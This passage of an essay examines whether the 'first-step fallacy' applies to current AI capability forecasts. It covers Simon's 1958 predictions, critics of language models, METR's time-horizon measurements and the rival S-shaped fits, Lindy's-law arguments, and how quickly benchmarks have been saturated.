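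- **A known cause of progress that can continue.** Without one, progress may stop short, as it does for Dreyfus's man in the tree or the climber on Mount Everest in *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*.

Armstrong and colleagues offer two ways to examine the cause of progress. One is to ask whether it is "grind", meaning hard work and resources that people can be confident will pay off, or "insight", which depends on new ideas that arrive at unpredictable times. The other is to ask whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the power of computer chips, does well on both tests because it has depended on many engineers and outlasted individual technologies.

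Knowing the cause also helps somewhat in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from the early part of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. Individual estimates remained widely scattered even when they knew the growth rate, so any one forecast was still unreliable.

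The 1958 claim that "only moderate extrapolation" was needed did badly on all four conditions. Newell, Shaw and Simon had no series of measurements showing that their programs were improving, and the running times they had measured were evidence against the claim. Proofs of known theorems gave no way to measure progress toward discovering important new ones. Wang showed that the theorems were unusually easy for a machine. Faster computers alone would not have taken the method much further, and new heuristics depended on insight.

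Chess was a better subject for extrapolation because playing strength runs on a scale from beginner to world champion, and faster machines could search further ahead. But a forecast would still have needed results from a series of programs over several years, which nobody had in 1958. Such results might have supported predicting that a computer would become champion, though probably not within ten years.

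The mathematician Richard Bellman objected immediately. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) took him to mean that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered each charge. The exchange did not make Simon more cautious. According to Mitchell, in 1960 he added a deadline to his broadest prediction as well, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do".

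## Whether the fallacy applies to current capability trends

Critics accuse people who forecast AI progress today of the first-step fallacy, even though these forecasters have several series of measurements to work from and Simon had none. The best-known series covers models from 2019 to 2026.

### The critics' case

In a lesson that seems to date from early 2025, Bergstrom and West criticized a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". They said optimists respond to every failure of a language model by saying that the models will only get better. They expected some improvement but thought the models' design set fundamental limits. By October 2026 some, but not all, of the shortcomings they listed had gone.

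- They counted mathematics among the things language models could not yet do. In July 2025 models from two companies reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- They thought that training on many languages made a model worse at each one, and that a narrower model would probably do better at any specific task. In the 2025 translation evaluation by Kocmi and colleagues, a general model was best or tied for best in most language pairs.
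- They warned of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation, like photocopies of photocopies. This has not stopped models from improving so far. One reason may be that developers can train on generated material that a program has checked, such as AlphaGeometry2's theorems.
- They also named scientific papers. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried AI agents (models that can take actions such as running code) on two research questions. The scientists who had worked on those questions rejected both results.
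- They said that models often hallucinate, or state invented facts with confidence. Models still do.
- They doubted that models could deal with rare events, and quoted the writer Ted Chiang on self-driving cars that hit an overturned truck because their training data contained so few. This claim is hard to test, since anyone who collects rare events for a test also makes it easier to train on them.

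The list has held up poorly as a set of fundamental limits, and the one on mathematics lasted about six months. But Bergstrom and West were objecting to the belief that further progress was inevitable. Someone who was sure in January 2025 that every item on the list would soon disappear had the same grounds for expecting progress on mathematics and on hallucination, but was right about the first and wrong about the second.

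Mitchell's more recent criticism, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, is that a model's abilities are uneven. A person who can solve Olympiad problems can be trusted with school arithmetic, but the same can't be assumed of a model. She describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but a solver might wrongly subtract the five small ones and say 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Newer models may not make this mistake, but for the models tested, a high score on one set of problems did not predict the score on a nearly identical set.

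Mitchell gives several reasons why benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, can make a model look more capable than it is. The questions may have been in the model's training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. One neural network, for example, was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. And people who write tests for humans assume that no test-taker has memorised large parts of the internet. ANALOGY's score on a test for school pupils was misleading in a similar way.

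### The charge of exponential blindness

Samuel Hammond thinks the critics are making an error of their own. In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he compares the launch of ChatGPT to the sea drawing back from the beach before a tsunami. He says people have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress and calls this "exponential blindness".

Sceptics who have been wrong several times deserve less trust the next time, but Gelernter used the same argument in 1960 to support a forecast about number theory that failed. Hammond's argument is better because he can also point to a measured trend. Its strength depends largely on what that trend measures and whether it will continue.

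### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, and the procedure goes roughly as follows:

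1. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. For some tasks it estimates the time instead.
2. A model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *t*: *p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log *h* − log *t*)</sup>). The fitting finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's results.
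4. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
5. METR then plots the logarithm of *h* against the date on which each leading model came out, and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth.

If β is 1, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*). If *h* is also two hours, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

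The first version of the test, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, including 66 very short ones and some machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. METR has since enlarged the set. The following figures for the first four models come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026. METR and Anthropic published those for the last two in May and June.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
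|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026, when tested | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. This change is small compared with the growth in the horizon, which has been more than 200-fold in three years.

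The line rises faster when it starts from a later year. In the January figures, the doubling time is about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Later estimates are around four months, including one from the UK government's AI Security Institute of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

These differences grow when someone extrapolates. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a little over ten times Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours. Models would reach 167 hours in about 22 months if the doubling time is 196 days, about 14 months if it is four months, and about ten months if it is 89 days. People will soon be able to check even the slowest of these forecasts.

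METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that science questions and mathematics contests, like software tasks, have horizons of 50 to 200 minutes that double every two to six months. A program can check the answers to all of these tasks.

### A rival curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that the same data fit a curve that levels off. The paper fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had considered such a curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

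Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they had chosen their curve to minimise the squared error in minutes, while METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the minutes. If a curve gives 8 minutes for a model with a horizon of 4, and 150 minutes for a model with a horizon of 160, the squared errors in minutes are 16 and 100, so the second miss counts for more. In logarithms, the first miss is a factor of two and the second is less than 7 per cent, so the first counts for far more. The early models therefore have almost no effect on a fit in minutes, yet they provide most of the evidence that growth was exponential.

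Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the slowdown. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two parts: its base ability, which comes mainly from more data and larger models, and its ability to reason at length, which developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own S-shaped curve. When the first flattens, growth in the second can keep the product rising quickly for a while. They put the turning point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, growth ends unless somebody finds a third technology as important as reasoning.

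Ge and colleagues prove that a product of such curves levels off after its last turning point. This follows almost directly from giving every part a ceiling, and they say that the plateau is "baked into" the model. They also tried a version in which both parts grow exponentially, and it fitted much worse, with an error of 2,875 compared with 204. That comparison is unreliable, because the exponential version turns into METR's own curve, which had an error of only 340, if the contribution from reasoning falls to zero. A more flexible formula should never fit worse than a special case of itself if the same procedure fits both, so the larger error must come from the fitting procedure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their figures aren't strictly comparable.

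Hammond wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models on the day of the paper, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The releases alone did not debunk it, because the models still had to be tested, but METR's later results strongly contradicted the S-shaped curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In METR's January table, the horizon was 60 minutes for a model released in February 2025 and 214 minutes for one released in August. If the inflection point was in June, the ceiling should therefore be less than 428 minutes, or about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the week of the paper, reached about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because Ge and colleagues had used an earlier set of tasks, but the gap is large.

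The two-part model did no better, so both camps underestimated growth. Its forecasts through July 2026 were nearly the same as those from METR's original trend line, which has a doubling time of seven months. Extending that line from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes gives about seven hours for March 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's result was at least 16 hours.

Sandberg and colleagues had warned that S-shaped fits tend to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Ge and colleagues' first curve did almost exactly that. But they called continued exponential growth plausible and offered their model as a "compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal". The abstract of a later version for the ICML conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is bolder, and still says that the inflection point has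 passed.

The two-part model and the exponential give different forecasts only after July 2026, when METR's test could no longer distinguish between them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If progress had slowed sharply over the summer, the graph would probably not have shown it.

### How long a trend should last

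Scott Alexander gave the most direct reply to Ge and colleagues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that no exponential lasts forever, but objects that people keep announcing a slowdown at whatever moment they happen to be looking. For instance, forecasters have repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off the following year, and the United Nations has repeatedly expected the same of falling birth rates.

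Alexander says that anyone who predicts a plateau should model what drives the progress, such as the construction of data centres, and say where it will run out. If they admit that they don't understand the process, they should instead use Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the form he uses, a trend that is *t* years old has a *t* / (*t* + *x*) chance of lasting at least *x* more years. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. By this formula, it has a one in two chance of lasting another seven years and a 2/9, or 22 per cent, chance of ending within two.

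Lindy's law would have been good advice in 1958. The early demonstrations were then about three years old, so the chance of progress continuing at that pace for the ten years Simon needed was 3/13, or 23 per cent. The rule therefore doesn't always favour extrapolation. But its estimate depends on which trend one measures. If the growth since 2024 is due to training in reasoning, as Ge and colleagues believe, the trend was about two years old in October 2026, and the chance that it ends within another two is one half. The real disagreement was over which trend is relevant, and Lindy's law can't settle that.

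In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander responds to the view that language models will never become generally intelligent without some new approach. He accepts this for the sake of argument and asks how long the new approach would take. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote. He uses Lindy's law to estimate an even chance of an equally important invention within nine years, and a 25 per cent chance within three. Companies have also already built the computers to exploit it, he argues. If the present method stalled, he expects they would try the proposals they already had until one worked, and progress would resume from where it had stopped.

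Alexander's calculation is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a limit on language models puts general intelligence centuries away. Dreyfus's own example of alchemy makes a similar point, since people did get gold from lead by another route. But Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. He replies to this kind of worry that the field now has far more researchers, which probably shortens the wait. The more serious weakness is that the calculation gives a date for the next big invention but doesn't show that one more will be enough. Dreyfus complained in 2012 that first-step thinking has a successful last step built in, and the calculation has the same assumption built in, with the last step one invention later.

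### What the horizon leaves out

A forecaster can be right that the trend in time horizons will continue and still be wrong about what will happen when it does. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of its researchers, lists common misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work alone, and the model may finish them in minutes. The researcher still believed in the main results, but thought that many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

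The shortage of long tasks limits the precision of METR's time-horizon estimates. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that covered most of the progress in 2025. It also cites METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the older set of tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, someone who appears to work for METR called the lack of long tasks a "real problem" and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was beyond what the test could measure accurately. They also made the fair point, in METR's defence, that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which all the models share, so a comparison between two models is more certain than the figure for either. If the long tasks were too easy, for example, the estimates for all strong models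 would be too high.

The shared uncertainty matters more for the shape of the trend line. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several curves are compatible with the data, which weakens confident claims of either an exponential or a plateau.

Measuring the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate is another limitation. In the example above, where the horizon was two hours and β was 1, the model managed 80 per cent only on tasks of half an hour. If the formula still holds at the extremes, the same model reaches 98 per cent only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. An employer who can easily check the work and try again may be happy with 50 per cent, but someone who needs the first attempt to succeed can rely on the model only for tasks much shorter than the horizon. The estimate by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a stricter standard shortens the horizon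 without slowing its growth much, at least up to 80 per cent.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the software tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. A biased sample would distort the trend less than the individual figures. If METR's recruits took twice as long as they should have on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the bias changed with the length of the task, for example if people were especially slow on long tasks because they had to learn an unfamiliar program first.

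It is also unclear whether an hour is a sensible unit of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that if ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress put together. In the table, the horizon reached 320 minutes over the whole history of the field, then rose by another 400 minutes in about three months. Hardly anyone believes the second step was the greater achievement. Recent progress looks like a gently rising straight line on the index of Epoch AI, a research institute that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Whether AI ability is growing exponentially therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

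### Tasks that a program can't score

METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so it needs tasks where somebody can specify success in advance. Much of what people do at work has a vaguer goal, which Simon treated as one mark of an ill-structured problem.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the models could not have read the answers. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, did all the engineering. The scientists who had written the papers judged the two results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

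Two cases are a small sample, and people may judge a rival answer harshly when they have spent months on the same question. But the split between engineering and research is informative. METR's tasks require something close to software that runs, whereas a research result has to be worth having, and the agents had no test for that. An observer who checked only whether the agents' code ran would have scored both attempts as successes.

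Reading METR's trend line as progress toward general intelligence assumes that a month-long project differs from an hour-long one only in length. This is the continuum assumption applied to task length. It could be true, and it has held up well so far, since models have progressed from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours, which people once doubted they would. But someone working on a project for a month also has to notice when the plan is wrong, find out what colleagues want and decide what to drop. Tasks with fixed instructions and automatic scoring will involve little of this, however long they are.

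*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study from October 2026, fits new models to METR's public data to get better estimates of the horizons. It uses separate charts to examine construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. The two issues are separate because better estimates wouldn't make the horizons a better measure of research ability.

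### How quickly benchmarks fall

In the seven historical cases, from checkers to translation, machines took decades to get from doing a task badly to doing it well, which fits Bar-Hillel's thesis about distance. On two recent benchmarks, machines improved much faster.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent. These scores come from different versions of the test. The original version had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

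The correction can explain only a little of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and every fault caused correct answers to be marked wrong, 29 sound problems would remain. A score of 5 per cent on the original set is two or three problems, or at most about 10 per cent of the sound ones.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test consists of small interactive environments, similar to video games, in which the player has to work out what to do without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported that the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that managed the model's memory using features designed by OpenAI. The difference of about 37 points came from the software around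 the model, so it is hard to say how much of the ability belongs to the model alone.

Bar-Hillel's thesis does not hold on these tests. Language models took about six years, from GPT-2 in 2019, to solve 5 per cent of problems like those in Tier 4, and then 14 months to solve nearly all of them. Anyone applying the historical pattern in July 2025 would have wrongly expected decades of further work.

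Benchmark scores rise quickly partly because people who build benchmarks want tests that current models fail, and so collect problems just beyond the models' reach. If every problem in a test needed between 95 and 100 points on some scale of mathematical ability, a model with 94 points would score zero and a model with 100 would solve every problem. A six-point gain in ability would therefore raise the score from zero to 100 percent. The steep rise shows that models have passed that band of difficulty, but it is weak evidence of how far they are from doing everything a mathematician does, such as choosing which problems to work on.

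A model that saturates a benchmark, leaving no room for higher scores, hasn't necessarily reached the goal that the benchmark was meant to represent. OpenAI's o3 passed the mark for the main prize on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024. Fifteen months later, the organisers had another test that people could solve completely, but on which the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. When GPT-6 Astra did well on that test, the organisers were again cautious and said they were not claiming that the model was generally intelligent. Deep Blue had also reached the top of its scale, chess, in 1997, but the next thing people wanted from a computer was not something chess could measure.

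Today's models are less confined than the early symbolic programs. Successive tests measured different things, and general models improved on each without anyone writing a new program for it. If the time models take to master a new test keeps shrinking across many kinds of test, that will be better evidence of general progress than any single score. The kinds of test still missing are those that nobody can mark automatically.

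### Comparing 1958 with the present

Current forecasters have a much stronger case than Newell, Shaw and Simon had for their "moderate extrapolation". METR's line joins the results of many models over seven years, even if *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* is right that it has few points. A single current model can also do many kinds of task, which the early programs could not.

The errors also differ in direction. Simon expected a computer chess champion 30 years too early, whereas people who extrapolated cautiously from METR's graph have so far predicted too little progress. Applying METR's seven-month doubling time in early 2025 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon would have given under four hours for March 2026. The measured figure was at least 16 hours.

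For the early search programs, a much faster computer added only a few steps to the longest solution they could find, whereas METR's horizons have multiplied. Work by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), which Ge and colleagues cite, suggests one reason. If a model can't recover from mistakes, halving its error rate per step lets it finish tasks about twice as long. With mistakes on 1 per cent of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 0.5 per cent, that length rises to 138 steps, and at 0.1 per cent to 693.

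Under this explanation, the horizon will stop growing if errors can't fall below some level, either because instructions are ambiguous or because nobody can say which step was wrong. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that a trend needs a causal explanation before anyone extrapolates it. Here the causes are partly known. Companies can buy more computing power for as long as they can afford it, but new methods such as training in reasoning have arrived at irregular intervals, and nobody knows when the next one will come.

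The way researchers choose problems has changed least since 1958. They still favour tasks with exact goals, now because a program can score them, which makes testing easy and lets developers train models with the same kind of scoring. Progress on these tasks should therefore be faster than on others, so a graph based on them will tend to overstate how much of human work is within reach.

The first-step fallacy charge therefore doesn't apply to someone who expects next year's models to complete longer software tasks than this year's, because that forecast is about the quantity METR has measured and covers a period much shorter than METR's record. It does apply to someone who treats METR's graph as strong evidence that general intelligence will arrive when the line reaches month-long or year-long tasks. That person needs evidence from long projects that people chose because they wanted the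 work done, and judged by whether they could use the result. Kirgis and colleagues ran two trials roughly of this kind, and the agents failed both.
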